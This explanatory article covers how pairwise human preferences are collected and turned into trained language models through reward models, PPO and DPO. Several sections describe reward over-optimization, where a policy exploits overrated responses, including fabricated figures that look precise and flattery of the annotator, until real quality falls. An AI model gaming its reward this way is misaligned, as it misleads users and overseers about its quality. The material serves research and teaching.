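# Pairwise Comparison of Model Responses in AI Alignment

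## How people's choices between two answers are collected

Pairwise comparison is a way of training an AI model on human judgment. A person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these picks and adjust the model until it tends to produce the sort of answer people pick. The technique is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. The companies behind the best-known chat assistants have used it.

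Researchers disagree about how much a developer can learn from a person's choice between two answers. Some regard it as the best signal people can give. Others object that one score cannot represent many people, that a choice doesn't show how much it mattered to the person making it, or that preferences are the wrong thing to learn. Much of this disagreement depends on who chooses, which answers they compare, and what instructions they receive, all of which developers decide before training starts.

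### From predicting text to answering people

In pretraining, developers feed a language model an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjust it to predict each next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The resulting model can plausibly continue almost any passage. At this stage, the text it returns (the response) is only a continuation of the text the user supplies (the prompt). Given a question, the model may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes this problem to the difference between predicting the next token on a web page and following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

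Developers can narrow the gap by hiring people to write good responses and training the model to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) observed that this training does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as choosing the wrong synonym. It also pushes the model to copy poor examples along with good ones.

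A formula that scored responses directly would avoid both problems, if anyone could write one. For summarization, one candidate was ROUGE, which measures the overlap between a machine's summary and one written by a person. When Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with human choices, it matched them about 57% of the time on summaries from their weaker models and about 50%, no better than chance, on summaries from their better ones. It is hard to imagine a formula that could score the tact of a letter or the soundness of advice. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert treats this as the core problem: nobody can state precisely what people want from a response, so developers rely on examples of people's choices instead. He adds that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

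People compare responses after pretraining, and usually after some supervised fine-tuning. Developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a single score. They then train the language model, called the policy in this setting, to produce responses that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). To turn people's choices into scores, developers normally use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of choosing one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores.

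### One comparison from start to finish

The summarization project that Stiennon and colleagues ran at OpenAI is a good example because they documented the work of the annotators, the people who compared the summaries, in unusual detail. They did so because of a problem in an earlier project. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that annotators in that project had often given high ratings to summaries the researchers thought were average, and that the trained models reflected those ratings.

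The prompts were Reddit posts from a public collection of about three million, each with a short summary by its writer. The researchers kept 123,169 posts that came from forums a general reader could follow and had summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. They limited the summary length so that it would affect the judgments less. More than half of the training posts came from a single forum about relationships. In one post, a twenty-year-old man asks for tips for his first date, a bicycle ride to the beach.

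For each post, the team then sampled several summaries. Sampling means drawing one of the many responses a model could give to the same prompt. Some summaries came from the current policy, some from the version it had started from, some from other baseline models, and some from the original Reddit writers. Two summaries could differ only slightly, with neither plainly wrong. For the beach post, one model's summary mentioned a girl the poster had met a few days before and included his question about what to bring, while another model's left the girl out but mentioned the cycling and the nerves.

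About 80 contractors compared the summaries. OpenAI recruited them through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling firms, Scale and Lionbridge, and paid them by the hour rather than per summary. New contractors first did paid training on a shared set of examples. For some examples, they were immediately shown which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

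Annotators read the two summaries before seeing the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean, a step the team called a "naive interpretation." This was a precaution, because someone who already knows the story fills in the gaps of a vague summary without noticing them. The annotators then compared the summaries on a nine-point scale that ran from confidence in one to confidence in the other. The written guidelines listed six qualities in rough order of importance: whether the summary captured the essence of the post, then clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They gave no rule for trading one quality against another, which annotators were expected to learn through practice and feedback.

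A response's position on the screen may also affect people's choices, since some people may favor whichever response comes first. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023), a study of how to compare two models with fewer human judgments, guarded against this by randomly assigning each response to slot A or slot B in the interface.

The researchers checked label quality throughout the summarization project. They sent most comparisons to only one annotator to collect as many labels as possible, but drew 10% to 20% of each annotator's questions from a common pool so they could compare annotators with one another. They also labeled some comparisons themselves and measured how often each annotator agreed with them, which was about three-quarters of the time on the main check. They ran a shared chat room, held office hours, discussed disagreements on video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers.

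Each record used to train the reward model contained only a prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. The six qualities were reduced to a single choice, and the record left out the annotator's interpretation of each summary and the nine-point confidence rating. The researchers did use the confidence ratings to select cleaner examples for testing. They also tried filtering the training data by confidence, but this did not help, because low-confidence labels still improved the reward model, though less than confident ones did.

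The finished dataset held 64,832 comparisons, which took annotators thousands of hours. The team tested its models by asking people to choose between each model's summaries and those by the original Reddit writers. People preferred the summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) 61% of the time after it was trained on human feedback. For a model ten times larger with only supervised training, the figure was 43%. For a feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters, it was about 70%, or about 65% after the researchers corrected for its summaries being longer.

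That was strong evidence that people's choices could teach a model something that imitation had not, but it has two weaknesses. First, the Reddit writers wrote their summaries quickly for other readers, and these were not very hard to beat. Second, the team could not afford to spend the same money on high-quality written examples and train a model on those, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from comparison and how much from careful, expensive data.

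### InstructGPT and the move to rankings

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from one narrow task to nearly anything a person might type. They started with GPT-3, OpenAI's large pretrained model from 2020, and called the result InstructGPT. Most of the prompts were requests that customers had entered on a test page for OpenAI's models. The team used no more than 200 from any one customer and removed personal details from the training set. The annotators wrote the rest, including the first batch, because people seldom gave the original GPT-3 plain instructions.

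Open-ended requests made the annotators' work harder, because they now had to judge sometimes sensitive material and guess what a stranger had wanted. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test that measured how closely candidates agreed with the researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking responses, and how well they answered delicate prompts. Candidates also reported which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge.

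On the new screen, an annotator saw between four and nine responses to one prompt. The annotator graded each from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice or failed to follow the instruction, and then ranked them all. Software split the ranking into pairs. A full ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses give six pairs and nine give 36. The reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts and roughly ten times as many pairs.

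Ranking responses produces pairs with little effort, but those pairs are not independent judgments. An annotator who places A above B and B above C has also recorded A above C, even if they never compared A and C directly, and they cannot record a circular preference. Because the pairs were correlated, the reward model overfitted after a single pass when the team shuffled them all together. It fitted its training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together fixed this. The interface encouraged annotators to mark responses that seemed equally good as tied, and the training code dropped the tied pairs.

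Annotators' choices also depend heavily on their instructions. When labeling training data, they were told to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. The researchers reversed this priority for the final evaluation. The same person could therefore have correctly followed the instructions in both phases and still chosen differently between the same two responses.

Annotators preferred responses from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. Annotators who had not contributed to the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Training on comparisons produced only part of this improvement, since supervised fine-tuning on written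 demonstrations had already improved the model beyond GPT-3 with worked examples.

### Live conversation and degrees of better

In both OpenAI projects, annotators judged finished text. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, instead collected choices during a conversation. The annotator wrote a message, saw two responses and picked one, and the conversation continued from that response. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons.

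Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach to instructions from OpenAI. Its researchers let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that varied judgments from many people would work as well as a smaller, more closely checked dataset. They also selected annotators differently, by spot-checking their writing rather than measuring their agreement with the researchers, guessing that people who wrote well and started interesting conversations would also judge well. Most of the data came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

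Bai and colleagues collected two separate sets of comparisons. For the helpfulness set, of about 118,000 comparisons, annotators asked for assistance and picked the better response. For the harmlessness set, of about 44,000, they tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and picked the *more harmful* response. The last 22,000 helpfulness comparisons used responses from models that the team retrained roughly every week on new data. The researchers later regretted the design of the harmlessness set. Each conversation continued from the worse response, so the responses grew steadily worse, and the model had many examples of bad behavior to learn from but few of how to respond well to a hostile user. They advised others to have annotators pick the better response throughout.

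Anthropic's annotators could also mark how strongly they preferred one response. The researchers discarded comparisons with the weakest mark and treated all the others as equal. Several projects simplified their ratings in a similar way. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for testing methods that learn from feedback, annotators could call a response "slightly better," and did so in around 18% of cases. Its researchers counted those choices the same as any other in their training experiments.

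Meta went further with strength labels for its Llama models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two variants of the model, and marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Meta gathered more than 1.4 million comparisons this way. It collected them in weekly batches because a reward model trained on an older policy's output loses accuracy as the policy changes. At first Meta used the strength labels directly, training the reward model to score the two responses further apart when the preference was stronger. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta dropped this method because its benefit diminished as the data grew. Meta instead used the labels as a filter and trained only on pairs marked "significantly better" or "better". After choosing, annotators could now also edit the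 winning response or prompt the model to improve it, which produced a three-way ranking of edited, chosen and rejected responses.

It remains unclear whether discarding close calls is wise. Stiennon and colleagues found that hesitant labels were worth keeping, but Meta discarded its own. The amount of data may explain the difference, since a team with 65,000 comparisons can spare fewer than a team with over a million. These projects mostly used strength labels to decide whether to include a comparison, and seldom to decide how much weight to give it.

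Meta also discarded some human choices when collecting safety data for Llama 2. Annotators marked whether each response was safe, and the company excluded every case in which someone had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed people would prefer the safer response anyway. A preference dataset can therefore reflect the developer's policy decisions as well as the annotators' choices.

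In both the Anthropic and Llama 2 procedures, the person who wrote the prompt also judged the responses. That person knows best what the prompt meant, but someone judging replies to their own words may reward agreement and flattery. Lambert therefore relays a question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the two roles should be separate. Separating them would make live conversation impractical, because the prompt writer would have to wait for someone else's choice before sending the next message.

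### Users as annotators

Once chat assistants became widely used, companies could collect comparisons from their users. ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two responses to the same message and asks which is better. Arena, a public website for comparing models, does the same and allows a tie. Image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures and record which one the user selects. Lambert notes that some companies train on such choices while others use them only to evaluate their models. He also reproduces a pair of responses that ChatGPT showed him, which were nearly identical in content.

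*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) describes the tradeoff in asking users to choose between replies. Users are the best judges of replies to their own questions, including questions on subjects no hired annotator knows. But nobody pays them to be careful, and a user who wants to get on with the conversation may click at random. The usual checks don't work because the company cannot insert test questions with known answers or ask a user to judge the same pair twice.

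Their remedy is to draw the two responses from two models, one known to be stronger. Suppose careful people prefer the stronger model's response with probability p. Cai and Li give each user an attentiveness level η between 0 and 1, and assume that the user picks the stronger model's response with probability

1/2 + η(p − 1/2).

If p is 0.7, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time, a user with η = 0.5 does so 60% of the time, and a user who clicks at random does so half the time. An algorithm estimates η from a user's history of clicks, and the company keeps only the data from attentive users. Estimating η requires outside information about p, because a careful user comparing two similar models can produce the same pattern of clicks as a careless user comparing two very different ones. In their main analysis, Cai and Li assume that the stronger model's average win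 rate is known and the same for everyone. Under this assumption, a thoughtful user who prefers the weaker model's style would look inattentive, and the filter would remove minority preferences along with random clicks.

### What recent pipelines do differently

The projects from 2020 to 2024 spread human effort over large numbers of everyday prompts. Newer pipelines get many of their comparisons without asking a person. Sometimes an AI judge makes the choice in place of a human annotator. *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data automatically, used language models to supply the labels, and the researchers tested them against human choices on 300 samples, with "tie" as a permitted answer. In other cases the task itself determines which response is preferred. A correct solution to a math problem can serve as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response.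 Lambert gives the example of a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A developer prompts a model once with the letter requirement and once without it, then stores both poems under the full request, with the first as chosen and the second as rejected.

AI developers now buy human comparisons from specialized vendors. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 under which a vendor delivers weekly batches for six weeks. The buyer expects to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones, while the two sides are still settling the instructions, and hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Buyers want comparisons of responses from their own current models, since responses from unrelated models make less reliable training data. The leading companies have not made public how they divide the work between people and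 AI judges. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

When people still compare responses, the material can be much harder to judge. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected choices between long research reports that AI agents had compiled from many sources. Their 16 annotators all held at least a master's degree. For each of more than 5,000 research questions, the team generated several reports, removed those with evident factual errors or muddled citations, and kept the best two. At least three annotators judged each pair of reports, and their majority vote determined the preferred one.

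Lv and colleagues reversed two habits of the earlier projects. They took three or more opinions per pair, whereas Stiennon and colleagues usually took one. They also sought out the close calls that Meta discarded, reasoning that comparing a strong report with an obviously weak one teaches little about fine differences in quality. The two changes probably go together, since a single opinion on a close call is the least dependable kind of label.

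Each stored record still consists of a question, a preferred report and a rejected report, but the choices have a new use. Lv and colleagues used them to train a model that writes a rubric (a weighted list of criteria) for each new question. They rewarded a rubric when an AI judge using it to score both reports ranked them as the human majority had.

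## How the choices are turned into a trained model

The idea behind the Bradley–Terry model, which developers use to turn choices into scores, is about a century old.

### From choices to scores

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a way to measure qualities that no instrument can measure, such as how extreme an opinion sounds. People compare the items two at a time. Thurstone supposed that each item has a fixed position on a hidden scale, but that the impression it makes varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve around that position. The closer two items are on the scale, the more often their order changes between comparisons, so the share of people who pick one over the other gives an estimate of the distance between them.

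In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the version that most preference training now uses. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The right-hand side is called the logistic function and is written σ(r_A − r_B). Once the scales match, Thurstone's bell curve gives percentages within about one point of the logistic ones. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) attributes the choice of the logistic version to a better fit with data and easier mathematics.

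Adding 10 to the scores of both responses leaves every prediction unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero. This also means that a score of 1.5 on one prompt can't be compared with a score of 1.5 on another. Developers usually shift the scores so that they average zero.

The same formula ranks sports teams and, on sites such as Arena, chatbots. Sun and colleagues point out that those rankings are much easier to produce. In the Arena data they cite, about 130 models were compared more than 1.7 million times, so each model appeared in over 26,000 comparisons on average. A response in a training set typically appears in only one, which is far too little data to work out a score for it alone. The reward model therefore has to predict the score from the text. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a final layer that outputs a single number. What it learns from one pair,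 such as that annotators dislike invented facts, can then carry over to responses that nobody has compared.

### The reward model's loss

Before training, the reward model's scores are more or less arbitrary. Developers adjust them to make the choices that annotators actually made as probable as possible, a principle known as maximum likelihood. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. A product of 60,000 fractions is too small to work with, so developers take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and flip the sign so that lower is better. Each comparison then contributes

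loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

and training lowers the average of this quantity over the dataset.

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.5 and response B 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that an annotator picks A is 73%. The table shows one training step with a step size of 0.1, and treats the two scores as numbers that can be adjusted directly.

| | Annotator chose A | Annotator chose B |
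|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of that choice | 73% | 27% |
| Loss | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| Strength of the push on each score | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| A's score afterwards | 1.53 | 1.43 |
| B's score afterwards | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| New predicted chance of choosing A | 74% | 70% |

The chosen response's score always rises and the rejected one's always falls, by the same amount. The strength of the push is 1 minus the probability that the model had given to the choice the annotator made. A choice that the model already expected barely moves the scores, and a surprising one moves them a lot. (In a real reward model the two scores come from shared parameters, so the step also changes the scores of other responses.)

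If 100 annotators compare the same two responses and 73 choose A, training adjusts the gap between the two scores until the model predicts a 73% chance of A being chosen. At that point, each choice of A widens the gap with a push of 0.27 and each choice of B narrows it with a push of 0.73, so the 73 pushes one way cancel the 27 pushes the other way. If all 100 choose A, nothing narrows the gap and it keeps growing. Most training pairs have only one label, so their gaps would also keep growing if the model were trained on each pair alone. The gaps stay finite largely because the same parameters have to fit many pairs whose choices partly conflict.

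### Training the policy against the score

Once the reward model is ready, developers use it to train the policy. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This repeats with new prompts. Developers use reinforcement learning because a response is a sequence of discrete tokens, so they cannot directly calculate how a tiny change in the policy's parameters would change the response's score. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits how much each update can change the policy.

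With nothing to hold it back, the policy would drift toward whatever text scores highest, including text unlike anything the annotators compared. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a prompt x and a response y, the quantity that training tries to raise becomes

r(x, y) − β ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

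Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy produces y, π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model does, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy is 20 times as likely as the starting model to give some response, the logarithm is about 3, and with β at 0.1 the response loses 0.3 points. The average of the logarithm over the policy's responses is the KL divergence.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety. Without it, the policy might give the same high-scoring answer every time it sees a given prompt.

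The best policy under this objective has an exact formula, and a short argument leads to it. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't bring any improvement, so the penalized score above must be the same for every response to a given prompt. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π gives

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each response's new probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then divided by Z(x), the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

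Consider a case with only two possible responses, A and B, which have the same scores as before, 1.5 and 0.5. The starting model has a 20% chance of giving A and an 80% chance of giving B. With β at 1, the best policy gives A 40% of the time. Lowering β weakens the penalty, which raises A's share to 65% at 0.5 and 99.98% at 0.1, even though A scores only one point higher than B.

This formula is impractical to compute for a real language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. PPO instead works toward the same optimum by trial and error.

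### DPO: the same objective without a reward model

PPO is often unstable and takes a lot of compute, since it needs several large models in memory and fresh responses throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to avoid it by rearranging the formula for the best policy. The formula is normally used to get the best policy from the scores, but it can also be solved for the scores if the best policy is known.

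Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β ln( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β ln Z(x)

The second term still contains the impossible sum, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the term drops out when one score is subtracted from the other:

r_A − r_B = β [ ln( π*(A|x) / π_ref(A|x) ) − ln( π*(B|x) / π_ref(B|x) ) ]

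The two-response example confirms this. With β at 0.5, A's probability rose from 20% to 65%, and the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old is about 1.18. B's probability fell from 80% to 35%, which gives about −0.82. The difference between the two logarithms is 2.0, and multiplying it by 0.5 returns the original gap of 1. The policy's probabilities are therefore enough to calculate the Bradley–Terry model's predicted 73% chance of choosing A.

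All that remains is to put this expression into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training in place of the unknown best policy:

loss = −ln σ( β [ ln( π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ) − ln( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ) ] )

Developers can now train the policy on the comparisons directly, as an ordinary prediction problem. At the start, the policy equals the starting model, so both ratios are 1, the predicted chance of the annotator's choice is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes ln 2 + ln 2, or 1.39. Multiplying it by a β of 0.5 gives 0.69, so the predicted chance rises to 67% and the loss falls to 0.41. If the annotator had chosen the other response, the same change would have raised the loss to 1.10.

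Each DPO step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, and it pushes harder when the policy's implied scores rank the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. However, the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the chosen response becomes half as likely as before and the rejected one an eighth as likely, the bracket is again 1.39 and the loss again 0.41, even though both responses have become less likely.

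In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at summarization and single-turn dialogue. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) conclude that a separate reward model can work better when data is scarce or the assumed model of choice is wrong, and that DPO is most attractive when the policy is flexible enough to capture the preferences by itself. DPO still relies on the older method's assumptions, because its derivation uses the Bradley–Terry formula to cancel Z(x).

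### Whether the order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that developers require more of the reward model than they need. If a developer uses it only to pick the best of several responses, a procedure known as best-of-N, the model needs only what they call order consistency, which means giving the truly better of any two responses the higher score. Doubling or cubing every score, for example, leaves the same response on top. The model does not have to get the percentages right, so developers do not need the Bradley–Terry model for this use.

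Sun and colleagues offer a simpler alternative to Bradley–Terry reward models. They split each comparison into two examples, one response labeled "won" and the other "lost," and train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from one response at a time. The classifier's raw output serves as the score. They tested this in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, picking the best of 500 responses each time. The classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry models, and their performance fell less as labeling errors increased. Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong, but human data usually has more errors than that.

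They also found that reward models improved when the comparisons paired responses to different prompts, especially when responses to the same prompt were very similar. This finding is harder to apply to human annotators, because the experiments used existing reward models in their place. A reward model can easily score a recipe and a piece of legal advice on one scale, but a person asked which is the better response may have no sensible answer.

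Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, but the size of the gaps also matters when developers train a policy with a KL penalty. In the two-response example with β at 0.5, a gap of 1 raised A's probability from 20% to 65%. With a gap of 0.1, A would still score higher than B, but its probability would rise only to 23%. Multiplying all the scores and β by the same positive constant leaves the policy unchanged, but widening some gaps and narrowing others produces a different policy.

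The size of the gaps also affects how fast training goes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model with perfect accuracy, meaning that it orders every pair correctly, can still train a policy extremely slowly. This happens when it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to write, because the algorithm then gets almost no signal about which way to move. The minimum training time grows in inverse proportion to the cube root of the variance of those scores. A less accurate reward model that spreads the scores further apart can therefore do better over the same period. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters it sometimes did, even when compared with training on the true scores. The spread also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for one language model may work badly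 for another. Order consistency, which is enough for choosing among finished responses, is therefore not enough for judging how well a reward model will train a policy.

### When a higher score stops meaning a better response

A reward model gives only an estimate of how people would judge a response, and training searches for the responses with the highest estimates. Some of these responses are good, and others are overrated. Past some point, training mostly finds overrated responses, and quality falls while the score keeps rising, a problem called over-optimization.

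Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure overoptimization in detail. Using human annotators would have required an enormous number of labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project instead. They treated its output, which they called the gold score, as the true measure of a response's quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and optimized against those models while tracking the gold score.

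The gold score rose, reached a peak and fell. Two simple formulas described the curves well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model, and let a and b be constants that depend on the reward model. The gain in gold score was

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-N
- d(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning

For best-of-N, the peak comes at d = a/(2b), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues worked out this formula from tests with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results with 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the policy had to move much further in KL divergence to reach the peak and to pass it.

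Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance from the starting model as a smaller policy's did.

Random errors alone can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the learned score were true quality plus independent, bell-shaped noise, picking responses with higher scores would still pick higher quality. If the noise varied as much as the quality, half of every point gained in the learned score would be real improvement. The gold score would rise more slowly than the learned score, but it would never drop. Liu, Shi and Sun describe one way a reward model's errors can differ from such noise. Training changes which responses the policy writes,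 so it can end up producing text that was rare or absent in the comparisons. A reward model that did well on the original data may be badly wrong about that text.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty prevented this only in a limited sense. A stronger penalty made the policy stop moving away from its starting point sooner, much as ending training early would have, but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. They warned that this finding might depend on their training settings.

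Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's choices to measure quality, and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the rise and fall in quality under these methods. The policy's own probabilities imply a score, and training can overoptimize that score in the same way.

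How far a policy can safely move should depend on how many comparisons stand behind the score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a rule for this. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

The smaller of K and ln M limits the achievable gain. Letting the policy move further than ln M brings no more real improvement and risks over-optimization. Ten times as many comparisons justify adding only about 2.3 to K. Taken at face value, the formula means that going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by about 40%.

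Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M over that range. Like Gao and colleagues, they used no human labels; their labeler was a 70-billion-parameter model. The square root of ln M fitted the peak gains closely, and far better than M or its square root did. But with their smallest reward model, ln M fitted about equally well, so the evidence that the gains grow very slowly with M is stronger than the evidence for this particular curve.

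### When training and labeling alternate

One remedy is to collect comparisons of the policy's new responses once it has changed, retrain the reward model and continue training, as Anthropic and Meta did in weekly rounds. Annotators then see the responses that the old reward model overrated.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with small models and a simulated labeler. Over-optimization shrank from round to round but never quite disappeared, and for most variants the gains tapered off after the third round. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked much better than using only the latest batch. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was also safer, because a policy that continued from a badly over-optimized version often failed to recover.

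Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study repeated rounds of training, in which the policy writes the responses used to train the next reward model and so influences its own future scores. Standard training ignores this influence and treats the current reward model as fixed. A policy optimized with the next round in view would gain little from an overrated response, since annotators would mark it down and its score would fall after retraining. Under standard training, however, the policy keeps producing overrated responses because they score well with the current reward model. Gauthier and colleagues argue that these responses then fill the next round's data, and that retraining on them can reinforce the errors the policy exploits, a result they call alignment collapse.

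They split the correct training signal into the usual signal and a term for the policy's effect on the future reward model. Their remedy is to add back this second term, which the usual signal omits. The simplest version lowers a response's score according to how much the reward model overrates it and how strongly the response would shift the reward model in retraining. Developers can't observe overrating directly, so a practical version estimates it from how the reward model's predictions changed between its last two updates.

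In a small artificial task with a known right answer, standard training approached the answer and then drifted away, while the corrected version reached it. The test on language models was modest, with a policy of about a billion parameters and a reward model in which only the last layer was trainable. AI judges both labeled the pairs and evaluated the results. On 817 questions designed to test truthfulness, a corrected model with access to the labeler's true preferences when computing the correction beat the standard model 440 to 256, with 121 ties. The practical version won by only 242 to 201, with 374 ties.

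These results show that the correction can help, but not that large systems collapse without it. The proof assumes that the reward model's loss has a single lowest point, which isn't true of large neural networks. Differences in setup may explain why Wolf and colleagues' result was more hopeful. In the artificial task, the reward model learned from only the 50 most recent samples, and collapse was most likely when the model was too small to represent the true scores. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping every comparison, which gives developers who alternate training and labeling good reason to do the same.

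### What the method assumes about people

Gao and colleagues found over-optimization even though their simulated labeler was close to an ideal annotator. It gave each response one score, its choices were always consistent, and its scores by definition reflected everything that counted. With human annotators, the method also depends on five assumptions about how people choose, each introduced at a particular step.

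**Every response has one score.** This assumption is necessary because the reward model outputs a single number for each response. If annotators choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the scores in each pair differ by 1. A and C then differ by 2, so the model has to predict that annotators choose A over C 88% of the time. It cannot represent choices that run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) notes that the same limit applies to Thurstone's model and to any other model that compares fixed scores plus random noise. If the circle is perfectly balanced, such a model fits the choices best by scoring all three responses equally.

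**The loss assumes that errors depend only on the score gap.** It needs this assumption to convert the share of people who choose a response into a distance between scores. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) states that the Bradley–Terry formula requires the noise in a comparison to have a logistic distribution, center on the true gap, and have the same spread every time. In practice, some pairs are harder to judge than others. If annotators split evenly between two tax explanations because they can't follow either, the reward model learns that the explanations are equally good.

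**Annotators are interchangeable.** Developers assume this when they pool everyone's choices into one average loss. In Sun and colleagues' account, the percentages describe a randomly drawn annotator, and each person's leanings are treated as noise around a shared score. If people want different things, that noise includes real disagreement, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that the separate groups can't be recovered from pairwise choices alone.

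Training the policy assumes that how often people choose a response shows how much it matters, because training trades points gained on one prompt against points lost on another. Suppose 95 of 100 annotators prefer a letter without a spelling mistake, and 60 of 100 prefer medical advice with the correct dose. The fitted reward gaps are about 2.9 and 0.4, so fixing the spelling raises the reward about seven times as much as fixing the dose. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) describes an earlier proof that when choices depend on something the reward model can't observe, such as who is choosing, Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by how often they would win on average, not by how much good they do on average.

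Every step relies on annotators being able to see what matters, and the search for high scores relies on it most. If annotators miss an error, it doesn't affect their choices, so neither the reward model's loss nor DPO's penalizes it. If the error also makes a response more appealing, for instance when a made-up figure looks precise, training will favor it.

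## The view that comparison is the best signal people can give

Because training depends heavily on human judgment, developers should ask people for the kind of judgment they make best. Defenders of pairwise comparison think people judge best when choosing between two responses. People can often tell which of two summaries is better even when they can't decide whether one deserves a 6 or a 7. Liu, Shi and Sun add that qualities such as politeness, tone and creativity are hard to specify with a single "correct" response for a model to imitate.

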